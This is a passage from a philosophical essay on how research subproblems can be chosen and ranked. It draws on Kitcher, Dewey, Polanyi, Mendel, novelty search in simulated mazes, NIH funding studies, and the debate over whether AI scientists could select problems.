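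A defender can accept that selecting a computation is an action but deny that this changes who sets the aims. The Robot Scientist selected experiments for days, but it chose them from a list that people had drawn up, to reduce uncertainty about a question that people had given it. Nothing in the program favoured one state of the yeast over another. The same could be true of a much more capable system, as long as it makes its selections only to improve the accuracy of its answers and people keep control of the physical steps.

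This answers the question about subproblems better than it answers the worry about safety. An experiment that reduces uncertainty may also injure somebody, and the formula will count the injury only if a person has given it a negative weight or ruled the experiment out. Kitcher has his arbitrator apply the moral limits before any maximising begins, and a machine would need the same protection. Branwen's point about competition also still holds, since it concerns what developers will build, not what they could build. But even if a choice is an action, it doesn't follow that it requires a new value judgement. If the aims and weights are fixed, choosing what to compute could be another application of the formula, though the calculation takes time that somebody must pay for.

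Ross King, who led the Robot Scientist project, defines an AI scientist as an intelligent agent that learns about the world through experiments, and does not share the wish to avoid agents. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) ranks such systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much they do without people. At Level 3, a system selects and runs experiments on a question that people have set. At Level 4, it also formulates subsidiary questions, while people control the main goals, the resources, the ethical limits and when they review the work. Level 4 comes close to Kitcher's division of labour, with a machine in place of both the experts and the arbitrator.

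King also thinks people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". If he means only the main questions, a defender of calculation can agree. But if people are also better at picking subsidiary questions, they are either applying the formula with better probabilities than any machine has, or doing something the formula leaves out.

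## The view that choosing a subproblem always takes judgement

People who choose subproblems well may rely on something that the value-of-information formula leaves out. Brown thinks it is close acquaintance with the practice in which a problem arises. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought it was a skill that scientists have but cannot put into words. On either view, nobody could choose a subproblem simply by tracing arrows and adding up figures.

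### Real doubts and paper doubts

Brown builds his alternative to Kitcher's account on the work of two American pragmatists, Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce criticised philosophers who thought they could begin an inquiry just by uttering a question or writing it down. He argued that inquiry requires "a real and living doubt". A person feels such a doubt as unease or surprise, and cannot get on with some activity until it is gone. For instance, a walker who comes to an unexpected fork in a path has to choose a direction, at least for now, before going on. Brown uses the term "paper problem" for a question asked without such a doubt, as when someone sitting at home asks whether the path might fork.

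Brown regards curiosity as idle until it uncovers a difficulty in something people are doing. The activity need not be useful. He mentions composing a concerto and constructing an axiomatic system in mathematics, and people can get stuck in either. So he does not simply prefer practical questions to theoretical ones.

Dewey located the doubt in a situation, which for him included the people, the relevant parts of their surroundings and what they are trying to do. Brown gives the example of a doctor who sees familiar symptoms and prescribes the usual antibiotic. No inquiry takes place if the patient recovers. But if the patient stays ill, the doctor no longer knows what the symptoms mean and does not yet have a definite problem. The diagnosis may be wrong, the microbe may resist the drug, or the patient may have stopped taking it. Each way of stating the problem leads to a different test,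 and choosing among them is much of the work of inquiry. Dewey wrote that "a problem well-put is half-solved". Brown goes further and says that nobody can settle the statement of a problem until they have solved it, because solving it may mean restating it.

This is a problem for the view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation, because the formula can't be applied without a list of possible answers and available actions. People gave the Robot Scientist its list of experiments. If Dewey is right, drawing up the list is part of the inquiry. A defender of calculation can reply that people may revise the list whenever they like and then calculate again. That seems correct, but the formula then ranks questions only between revisions, and it can't be used to decide when to revise the list or what to add.

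### How much a problem matters

Brown measures the "immediate significance" of a problem by how badly it disturbs a practice and how much that practice matters. A slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines is a serious problem because so much of medicine depends on vaccination. A problem that undermines the foundations of high-energy physics may also be quite significant, even for someone who thinks the field matters little. Brown doubts that a significance graph would show either problem's significance, unless such problems always happened to have more arrows.

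On this account, researchers who want others to take a problem seriously must not only trace its connections but also give positive reasons for doubt, show that the disturbance is serious, and perhaps argue that the practice is worth continuing. Brown notes that reviewers of grant proposals already ask similar questions.

Brown also departs from Kitcher by ending the chain of reasons with practices that people already carry on, rather than with practical aims and natural curiosity. He says that scientific practices come to matter through a complicated history, but that we can be more certain that they matter than of any theory of why they do. This means he doesn't have to justify pure science by appealing to curiosity. But he leaves a taxpayer's question about why high-energy physics is so valuable as unanswered as Kitcher left his own question about curiosity.

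Brown does not treat his measure as a calculation, though it looks like one, with the disturbance to a practice weighted by the practice's importance. He says he is not proposing that anybody assign coordinates. He thinks that to understand a claim about a problem's significance, people need to know the practice and how the problem disrupts it, and need some sympathy with the practitioners who find the disruption confusing or troubling. These are good reasons to expect an outsider with a diagram to judge badly, but they don't show that a well-informed person couldn't rank two problems. Funders have to rank problems anyway, and Brown's measure gives them little help with the hard cases. For example, when a laboratory is choosing between two cloning experiments, an embryologist may face a serious obstacle and a breeder a minor one, and the laboratory can't use the measure to decide which counts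 for more.

Noticing a disturbance may also not require a person. Dewey held that people are doubtful because the situation itself is doubtful, and that the doubt lies in a real mismatch between living things and their surroundings. A program that compared a clinic's prescriptions with its patients' recoveries might detect a failing antibiotic before any doctor felt uneasy. Peirce wouldn't count this as the start of an inquiry, because he required somebody to feel the doubt, but the drug would be failing whether or not anyone felt it.

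### Two arguments against deriving significance

Brown argues first that links to a source are not sufficient for significance. Descartes imagined an evil demon that deceives people about everything. If the demon exists, nobody can trust any observation or reasoning, so the question of whether it exists bears on every field of science. A significance graph could connect this question to all of them, yet no scientist worries about it.

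A defender of Kitcher can answer that a link may carry almost no weight, and the value-of-information formula supports this answer. If there is no demon, researchers should carry on as they are. If there is one, all their evidence is worthless, so they have no reason to change course. Since the best action is the same in both cases, learning whether the demon exists would be worth nothing, even if some experiment could reveal it. The formula also rules out another of Brown's examples, the exercises in a college physics course, which have many connections to physics but whose answers are already known.

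But this reply depends on weights, which Kitcher's graph does not have. Kitcher might instead refuse to draw the arrow to the demon, arguing that an arrow stands for inherited significance and not for just any logical connection. Somebody would then have to decide which connections should get an arrow. Brown's argument therefore works against the unweighted graph but not against one with sensible weights on its links.

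Brown's second argument is that links are not necessary either, because a new field can matter a great deal while having few of them. His examples are evolutionary theory, mathematical logic, computer science, climatology, chaos theory and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). He thinks these fields initially attracted far more interest than their links to earlier science, practical use or natural curiosity could explain.

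But an inquiry with few links can still inherit a lot of significance. A single arrow from a very important question could be enough, and evolutionary theory had one from the question of where species come from, which is as likely as any to arise from natural curiosity. Brown himself doubts that any inquiry is completely disconnected from earlier ones. Cellular automata are a harder case for Kitcher. If people found them fascinating for their own sake, their significance was not derived. If people suspected that they would turn out useful, that suspicion went beyond what workers in the field knew, and Kitcher's graph records only what they know.

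The second argument matters less for subproblems than for whole fields. People take up a subproblem to further some goal, so it has at least one link from the start. The difficulty is saying how strong that link is.

### Significance that grows out of research

A new field may also create questions that nobody could have derived from earlier aims, because nobody could have asked them. Rouse (2015), in *Articulating the World*, gives the history of genetics as an example. In the nineteenth century, heredity was a broad and confused topic that included evolution, family descent and attempts to justify social hierarchies. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his group then bred standardised fruit flies and used patterns in how traits were inherited to map genes to positions on chromosomes. Once they had this system, biologists could ask which chromosome carried the Sepia gene. Even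 the claim that it was not on chromosome 4 made sense only in relation to a whole map of traits, genes and positions.

Rouse does not think such questions matter merely because specialists can now ask them. He writes that the maps would have been a trivial curiosity without the promise that they would reveal something about living things more generally. At first the promise was vague, and geneticists had to pursue the details before they could say what the details were good for. Their idea of a gene changed several times along the way.

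Research may also change what people want. The word "climate" once referred to a fairly constant feature of a place. It now also refers to a global system that can shift suddenly, so people have a new reason to care about past climates. Rouse therefore rejects the view that people bring their interests to science and the facts then determine how to serve those interests.

*Rouse-ing out the Legitimation Project* criticizes Rouse's wider approach as too relativistic to do what he wants it to do. Applied to significance, the worry would be that any group of specialists could declare its own puzzles important. The genetics case partly answers this worry, because the maps had to show promise for something beyond mapping itself.

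That answer brings Rouse closer to Kitcher than he may like, because a promise to illuminate the rest of biology is a link, even if a weak one. But Rouse adds a reason to think that nobody could have given the link a reliable weight at the time. He also describes how biologists who study the evolution of development agree on many of the central results but disagree about whether these extend the existing theory of evolution or require revising it. The two camps may, as a defender of calculation will say, be assigning different probabilities to the same outcomes, but the formula doesn't determine whose probabilities a funding body should use.

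### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1957) thought that experienced scientists do make such estimates, often well. *Problem Solving* describes recognising a problem "which can be solved and is worth solving" as itself a discovery. The investigator has to guess at something hidden but within reach, and compare the likely difficulty of the task with the abilities of those who will attempt it. They must also judge whether the solution will be worth the talent, labour and money it requires. Playing safe can waste as much as failing, because it can use exceptional gifts to produce mediocre results.

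These are almost the same considerations that Kitcher's arbitrator weighs. Polanyi disagreed with the view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation, specifically over where the estimates come from. Polanyi (1966) held in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that they use tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully state. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* gives his best-known formulation, from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell".

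Polanyi's favourite example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards that side, along a curve whose radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it does not keep a rider upright. He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon began to anticipate the shocks but could not identify the syllables that preceded them. Medical students struggle for weeks to make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and afterwards they cannot say exactly what they have learned. Polanyi believed that scientific discovery differs from this kind of perception only in degree.

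In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi supported the idea with a paradox from Plato's *Meno*. Either people know what they are looking for, and there is no problem, or they don't know, and they cannot expect to find it. Polanyi thought only tacit knowledge could resolve this, but Michael Bradie argues in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that one can dispose of the paradox without it.

One of Polanyi's own examples suggests how people can recognise a solution they did not already have in mind. Somebody doing a crossword can test a new word against the clue and the number of letters. The philosopher Thomas Nickles similarly defined a problem as a set of constraints on the solution, together with the demand that somebody find it. People can therefore state a problem quite precisely without knowing its answer. But the constraints only help them recognise a solution, not decide which problems are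 worth solving, so Polanyi's claim about choosing problems could still be right even if his use of the paradox fails.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum raised a more damaging objection, which Stefania Ruzsits Jha discusses. He asked how Polanyi's account can distinguish a real discovery from a cherished speculation that comes to nothing, if the clues that guide scientists are both fallible and impossible to specify. Jha replies that in Polanyi's theory scientists start from knowledge they share with a community, which reduces the risk of error. Shared knowledge cannot remove that risk, since people with the same training may have the same blind spots. Outcomes ultimately separate good hunches from bad ones, and an outsider can record outcomes without understanding the hunches.

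### A difference in kind?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that current machines cannot make this sort of judgement. Their paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, discusses AI agents that combine a language model with tools, memory and access to published papers. It calls problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving. They argue that choosing a problem means combining its theoretical importance, its tractability, the needs of a community, the available resources and the human desire to understand the world. They think the way people combine these resists formal specification, citing Polanyi and Nickles in support.

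They illustrate the claim with the search for solid materials to carry ions in batteries. A program called MatterGen can propose new inorganic materials with whatever property its users specify. But its users must first decide whether to ask for high conductivity, stability where the material meets another part of the battery, or ease of manufacture. This requires judging which bottleneck most holds the field back and which candidates a laboratory could test.

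Bisht and colleagues add that AI makes people's own choices worse. Institutions tend to measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant, a mistake known as the McNamara fallacy. Researchers with a powerful tool likewise look for problems that suit it, and Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that using AI narrows the range of topics scientists study.

Their other premises concern how developers train the models. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of what people learn at the laboratory bench, such as which recipes fail without an unwritten extra step. Developers then adjust the models towards answers that human raters prefer, which pulls them towards conventional opinion.

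Bisht and colleagues tested for such convergence with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed ten new hypotheses extending each paper. The researchers converted the hypotheses into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measured their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 for hypotheses from the same model and nearly as high, at 0.64, for those from different companies' models. In biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, rather than one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

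This is good evidence that consulting several models adds less variety than one might hope. It is weaker evidence about selection, because models that propose similar ideas might still be good at picking the best of them. The experiment also compared the models only with one another, not with scientists who had read the same papers.

The other premises don't establish a difference in kind either. People now choose the problem before they switch on the system, but this only describes how they use it. In the battery example, which property currently limits performance is largely an empirical question, and a program with good estimates could help to answer it. People make a value judgement when they must trade conductivity against something like recyclability, which Bisht and colleagues also mention.

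They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds, and they do not dispute claims that AI works autonomously there. They say the difficulties they describe grow as errors become slower and more expensive to find. Mathematics therefore differs from other fields in degree. If choosing a subproblem were different in kind from solving one, quick checking would not help with the choice, because a proof checker can confirm a lemma without showing that anybody needed it.

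The historical example that Bisht and colleagues give also counts against human judgement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded the result, but crystallographers, despite their tacit knowledge, were hostile to it for several years. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

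### Skills that nobody has written down

Polanyi's case against computers assumed, reasonably in 1966, that his opponents believed thinking consists of steps that people can identify explicitly and a computer can then reproduce. He answered that much of thinking does not consist of such steps. If a programmer had to write down every step, his answer would be decisive. Turner, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science*, describes the obstacle such a programmer would face, which is that people have no straightforward access to their own implicit understanding and may notice part of it only when they meet somebody who does not share one of their habits.

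Developers of trained models avoid this obstacle. They supply examples, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. The trained model still works by arithmetic, but nobody wrote the rule it follows or can read its numbers as a list of reasons. A model can therefore acquire a skill that its developers cannot state, much as Polanyi's medical students did.

Bisht and colleagues themselves report a case in which a model chose experiments. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained the model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The trials it selected for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. The model had learned from just the kind of knowledge that the published literature omits. People had set the goal, and the model had clear results to learn from because a trial either produced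 the compound or did not.

Polanyi had two other arguments, but neither helps his case here. He said that nobody should ascribe thought or feeling to a machine, however well it imitates their outward signs. He also denied that a procedure with definite rules could produce a discovery, because anyone could retrace its steps. Researchers who want a good list of experiments need not care whether the machine has feelings or whether its output counts as a discovery.

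So the argument from tacit knowledge shows at most that people cannot write an explicit formula for choosing subproblems, not that a machine cannot choose them. Bisht and colleagues accept this in effect, because they say that autonomous AI scientists are possible and propose ways to build them. They want developers to train models on public peer reviews, especially reviews of research proposals, which record how experts judge an idea before anyone knows the results. For choosing the next experiment within an investigation, they recommend expected information gain, the kind of score that defenders of calculation already use.

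Training on reviews would run into a problem they describe elsewhere in the same paper. A model that learns from raters' preferences moves towards consensus, and reviewers are raters too. It might learn to predict which proposals a committee would like, and so repeat the committee's mistakes. Developers could correct for this by also training on what the projects later achieved, but those results take years, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found.

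Such a model would also learn the reviewers' values. Reviewers who favour a cloning experiment because it may help breeders, or because it may explain how embryos grow, are weighing practical use against curiosity, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn those weights along with their expertise. Its users could then choose subproblems without making any value judgements themselves, but only because the reviewers had already made them. Since nobody would have written the weights down, the public could compare them with its own only by looking at which subproblems the model selected.

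## The view that useful subproblems cannot be recognised in advance

On a third view, researchers discover many of the links that matter only by doing the research. They therefore often have no idea beforehand what a subproblem might lead to, though they need some idea to rank subproblems, whether by formula or by trained judgement. In such cases, neither a person nor a machine can derive a subproblem's significance from the goal in time to choose it.

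### Mendel's peas

Jeremy Simon raised this problem for Kitcher in *The Proper Ends of Science* (2006). In a passage that Magnus quotes, Simon points to Galileo, Boyle and Semmelweis, who studied questions that interested few others at the time but later seemed vitally important. A well-ordered agenda follows the wishes of the whole public, so Simon fears that it would have left out such work.

Magnus replies that these three arguably worked on central concerns of the science of their day, and offers Gregor Mendel as a better example. Mendel crossed pea plants and counted how often each trait appeared in their offspring. He found regular ratios that later became a starting point for genetics, but his work was not recognised until years after his death. Magnus concedes that nineteenth-century deliberators would not have chosen Mendel's work, and that science was better off for having included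 it.

Simon's own solution is to treat a question as legitimate if it interests anyone. That would allow Mendel's questions, but it would also allow the question of how many times the letter "e" appears in a library's books, if one person cared about the total. It does not help a laboratory choose between two experiments when it can afford only one.

Magnus considers three ways of defending Kitcher. The first is to draw the significance graph with the connections that really hold. On this graph, Mendel's pea experiments would have inherited significance from the question of how heredity works, even though hardly anyone at the time saw the link. Kitcher already idealises his deliberators in other ways, so he might let them see this graph too.

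But the deliberators would then have no reason to choose the research that reveals those connections, so this defence undermines the procedure it is meant to save. To know that research on peas is relevant to heredity in general, they would have to know that other organisms follow similar rules, which is much of what geneticists had to find out.

A defender might instead suppose that the deliberators know only that peas have some important bearing on heredity, not what it is. The experiments would then keep their value. But real laboratories and computer programs have nobody to give them such a hint.

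Another defence is for the deliberators to set aside some money for long shots, which Magnus calls "larks", after scientists tell them that research often has surprising consequences. Kitcher's procedure allows this. But as Magnus points out, it doesn't help a community decide which seemingly impractical projects to fund. A funder could choose mechanically by drawing lots, but that wouldn't show which projects inherit significance.

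The remaining defence is that abstruse research typically addresses big questions that people are naturally curious about, so a community can favour projects that do this. Magnus worries about how heavily this defence relies on curiosity, and Mendel's case gives a further reason for doubt. Curiosity about heredity could have justified research on heredity in general, but it would not have helped anyone work out which subproblem to pursue, such as whether to count peas or trace likenesses within families.

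### Choosing without a common plan

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that nobody should try to direct research from the centre. He asks how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. Sharing out the pieces equally would fail, because few pieces in any one lot would fit together. Giving every helper a full set of duplicates would be only a little better. The helpers should work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who directed every move would make the group no more effective than one person.

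Polanyi thinks scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's published results and adjusting their own work. Since nobody knows the end result, they can only advance step by step, and they do best when the most competent person decides each step.

Polanyi thought practical benefits were even harder to foresee. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and had to say what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. The atomic bomb, which Polanyi regarded as an application of the theory, came a few months later. He adds that Einstein could not have taken this into account, because building a bomb still required a dozen or more major discoveries. Polanyi calls such benefits "doubly unpredictable", since they are by-products of steps that are themselves unpredictable.

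Polanyi also describes a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities its recommendations, which seem to have had almost no effect. At Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of physical chemistry, nobody drew his attention to the chemists' proposal for a new school of analytical chemistry. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. It is weak evidence for that claim, because nobody carried out the plan and its results are therefore unknown.

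The jigsaw argument is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Each helper can see which piece fits next without seeing the finished picture. Polanyi likewise believed that experienced scientists can recognise a good problem close to their own work. He therefore denies that people can derive subproblems from a distant practical goal, but he does not deny that they can recognise some useful ones.

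Mendel's case is also awkward for Polanyi. Mendel chose his own problem and published his results, yet for decades other scientists failed to adjust their work to them. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time. He thinks scientists have to take that risk to keep out cranks.

### What unpredictability justifies

Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, examine arguments like Polanyi's and find that people use "unpredictable" in two senses. In the first, people put existing knowledge to an unforeseen use, as they did with quantum physics in the laser. In the second, a researcher gets a result that the thinking behind the experiment cannot explain, and follows it in a new direction. For example, scientists studying how an electric field affects bacteria noticed that the cells had stopped dividing. A compound containing platinum from the electrode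 had stopped them, and it became the cancer drug cisplatin.

Bedessem and Ruphy argue that practical aims lead to more of these surprising results than curiosity does, contrary to what defenders of free research often assume. Pure science tends to isolate a phenomenon and control everything around it, which leaves unknown causes little chance to interfere. It also favours broad theories, which scientists are slow to abandon and can often stretch to cover an odd result. Physicists built apparatus specifically to find the Higgs boson, so its discovery in 2012 was hardly a surprise. People with practical aims more often have to intervene in a system they only partly understand. Researchers testing Avastin, a drug meant to stop tumours from growing new blood vessels, found that it could stimulate tumour growth, which led to new work on the mechanism.

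Bedessem and Ruphy rely on examples and do not count surprises in either kind of science. The cisplatin example also fits their argument badly, since the discovery began with a laboratory study of bacteria. They are more persuasive about what should happen after a surprise. Researchers need to be free to change direction, which is different from being free to set their own aims. A funder can fix a practical goal and let researchers choose and revise their route to it, while scientists who choose their own aims may still have to plan every step. In *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), they urge people who debate science policy to focus less on who sets the agenda and more on how flexible scientific organisations are.

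Unpredictability is a reason to avoid fixing the whole list of subproblems at the start, but not to give up the goal. The Robot Scientist already updated its choice of experiment after each round of results, but it had no way to pursue a result outside the hypotheses it could consider.

### A robot in a maze

A goal can also mislead people about what will bring them closer to it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers when somebody pulls. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, even though pulling looks more direct.

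Lehman and Stanley tested this idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary program bred new networks from the ones with the highest scores. In one version, a network scored well if the robot's final position was close to the goal, measured in a straight line. In another, called novelty search, it scored well if the robot finished far from where other robots had finished, regardless of where the goal was. A third version assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs of each version produced a robot that reached the goal.

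| What the program rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, against 56,334 for the version that rewarded closeness to the goal. The hard maze has dead ends that run towards the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Rewarding closeness kept producing robots that got stuck in the dead ends, and worked no better than scoring robots at random. With novelty search, a simulated two-legged robot walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 when the program rewarded distance.

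These results show that a sensible-looking rule for choosing the next step can be useless. But the rule used straight-line distance as a proxy for progress. Distance along the corridors would not have led robots into dead ends, but the program would have needed a map of the maze to measure it, much as a planner needs to know how a goal and its subproblems are linked. The experiment therefore supports the third view only where nobody knows those links.

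Novelty search, which ignored the goal, had limits too. When two walls were removed from the maze, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering around outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley had also decided what counted as new, choosing the robot's final position, which suits a maze. When they instead treated robots that finished equally far from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The program also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, so that it could stop when one did.

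Researchers have since solved other misleading problems of this sort without rewarding novelty, by splitting the objective into several parts and selecting for those, so giving up the goal is not the only remedy. Krenn and Champion (2026) nonetheless propose turning curiosity, surprise and novelty into objectives that an artificial scientist could compute. Novelty was easy to compute in the maze, where it could be a distance between two points. It is much harder to say what makes an experiment or a lemma new in a way that is likely to matter.

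### Where medical grants pay off

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research, consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which deal with a disease or a part of the body. Researchers can therefore check whether a grant's benefits appear in the area the funder intended. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, linked grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the company patents that cited them, whatever disease the patents concerned.

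The NIH may give more money to areas that are already promising, so comparing well-funded areas with others could mislead. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the NIH's funding rule, under which committees score applications and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Whether an application falls just above or just below the cutoff is largely a matter of luck. An area where more than half of the borderline applications are funded therefore gets a windfall, and they examined whether such windfalls led to more patents.

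They estimate that an extra $10 million leads to 2.7 more company patents, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. In separate estimates, which do not add up to the total, they found 1.4 extra patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 outside it.

Azoulay and colleagues also found indirect evidence about whether the NIH can anticipate which research areas will be most productive. If it could, and gave those areas more money, estimates that ignored differences between areas would overstate the effect of funding. Allowing for these differences hardly changed the estimate for patents that directly cited NIH-funded work, which fell from 2.6 to 2.5 per $10 million. The researchers suggest that the NIH may lack this foresight. *NIH funding helps generate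 private-sector patents* (2017), by three of the same researchers, reports no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often they helped to generate patents.

This is better evidence than a list of famous surprises, because it includes the grants that led to nothing. But a benefit outside the funded area may still have been predictable. If a cancer institute pays for work on how cells signal to one another, the researchers may know that other diseases involve the same signals. The patents show that an institute's name is a poor guide to where benefits will appear, but the applicants may have had a much better idea. Patents are also only a proxy for benefit. Some are worthless, and a citation doesn't prove that the inventors needed the paper.

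### Putting a price on exploration

A defender of calculation can reply that people can calculate an expected value even when outcomes are unpredictable. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down, but can set premiums from the proportion that do. A funder could likewise estimate how often long shots succeed and how much a success is worth. Kaaronen's *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry* (2018) recasts Polanyi's case for scientific freedom in related terms, as a balance between exploring for new information and exploiting what people already have.

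Suppose a safe project has an expected payoff of 1.5, and a long shot that costs the same has a payoff of 100 if it succeeds. If one long shot in 50 succeeds, each has an expected payoff of 2 and is the better choice, even though nobody can say which one will succeed. If only one in 100 succeeds, the expected payoff is 1 and the safe project is better. The choice therefore depends on a success rate that few people could guess accurately.

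Somebody also has to choose the group of projects over which a frequency is calculated. Mendel's work could be grouped with studies of heredity, experiments in plant breeding or projects by friars working outside universities, and each group may have had a different rate of success.

In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher doubts that people have the frequencies they would need to plan science as a whole, but grant records may provide some for particular fields. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes economic development through science and technology, summarises a study of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Nearly 31% produced research that company patents later cited, and 8.4% led directly to patents.

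These rates cover only projects that received funding, so they are weak evidence about projects that reviewers turned down. The windfall method does better near the cutoff, because it estimates what additional money achieves. It also shows that large successes are rare, since each extra $10 million produced only about 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached advanced development, or one for every $125 million. Because a few patents are worth far more than the rest, even a large set of records may contain too few of these valuable ones to give a reliable average. A funder would also have to decide whose benefits to count, since a price based only on the funded disease would leave out about half of the patents. The records are also old by the time they are useful, so they show what research used to achieve.

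Where trials are easy to repeat, people can measure how often an approach succeeds. Rewarding novelty succeeded in 39 of Lehman and Stanley's 40 runs in the hard maze, which is good reason to reward it in a similar maze. Yet the success rate fell to 5 in 100 when they removed two walls. Kitcher similarly warned that an institution's success in one situation might be offset by failures "if the circumstances were slightly different". A funder could also award part of its budget by lottery and track the success rate of projects that reviewers would have rejected. This would take years, though, and the funder would have to pay for the exploration before knowing what it was worth.

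With reliable figures for how often past projects of each kind succeeded, a funder could calculate how large Magnus's reserve for long shots should be, but not which long shots to include. It would assign the same estimated value to every project in a group, even if one will found a new science and the rest will lead nowhere. The funder can use smaller groups only if each still contains enough past projects to give a reliable rate. A project that depends on a link nobody has yet imagined may have hardly any precedents.

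## Whether the links fix an order of importance

Even if researchers know every link that bears on their goal, they cannot use a significance graph alone to rank their projects. As Magnus points out, the graph shows that some projects matter, but not how much each matters compared with the others. On this reading, Kitcher's deliberators fill the gap by voting on how to divide effort among projects. Voting may work for a few large projects, but no public could vote on the thousands of lemmas and experiments below them.

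The obvious repair is for the public to give each source a numerical value and for experts to give each link a numerical weight. Each link to an item would then pass down the value of the item above, multiplied by the link's weight. This rule is local, meaning that an item's value depends only on its immediate neighbours. A program could apply it to a graph with millions of items, and a researcher who learned something about one link could change its weight without changing the others.

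Even without weights, the links limit the value of some questions. For example, the seasonal study of syphilis could never be worth more than learning the cause. This limit does not rank two questions that both fall under it. The local rule would rank them, but it fails in some very simple cases.

### Questions that matter only together

Suppose a breeder wants to know whether two genes lie on the same chromosome, because offspring tend to inherit such genes together. Each gene is equally likely to be on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2, independently of the other. The breeder gains 100 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise.

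Without research, the breeder will be right half the time, for an expected payoff of 50. Locating only one of the genes does not help, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Locating both guarantees the payoff of 100. Each question is therefore worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 50, which makes them what economists call complements.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) gives the same example in terms of uncertainty. There are two random bits and a third that records whether the first two differ. Knowing only one of the first two leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the third, while knowing both leaves none.

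Other questions are substitutes, meaning that answering one makes the other less valuable. In the earlier syphilis example, learning the cause was worth 20 to the health authority. Suppose two laboratory techniques could each identify the cause with certainty. Either technique alone is worth 20, but both together are also worth only 20, because the authority would learn nothing new from the second.

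| | First question alone | Second question alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (the two genes) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Substitutes (the two techniques) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A local rule has to give each question one number, and no choice of numbers works for every purpose. Adding the separate values gives 0 for the genes and 40 for the techniques, and both totals are wrong. The method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for games in 1953 gets the totals right. It averages what each question adds across all possible orders of answering the questions, which gives 25 to each gene question and 10 to each technique. But a laboratory that used these numbers and could afford only one project would choose a gene question, which is worthless alone, over a technique worth 20.

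Complements also occur in ordinary evidence. In the version of the syphilis example where relieving symptoms has a payoff of 70, the seasonal study is worth nothing. A study of whether cases cluster in households would also be worth nothing alone if it had the same chances of a positive result as the seasonal study. But if the two results are independent given the cause, two positive results would raise the probability of a microbe to 0.8, and the expected payoff of targeting it to 80. Two positive results have a probability of 0.4 and would gain the authority 10 over relieving symptoms, so the two studies together are worth 4. An investigator who rejected every study that was worthless alone would run neither.

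### Questions that support each other

A significance graph may also contain loops. Biologists sequence DNA partly to learn about enzymes, for example, and some enzymes interest them partly because they improve sequencing. A local rule then cannot finish with one item before starting on the other, and has to solve for both at once. For a whole graph, the equation is

v = b + Wv

Here v lists the values of the items, b lists the significance that each has as a source, and W is a table of link weights. The entry in row A and column B is the share of B's value that A inherits. (Researchers have used equations of this form to rank lemmas by their place in a proof library.)

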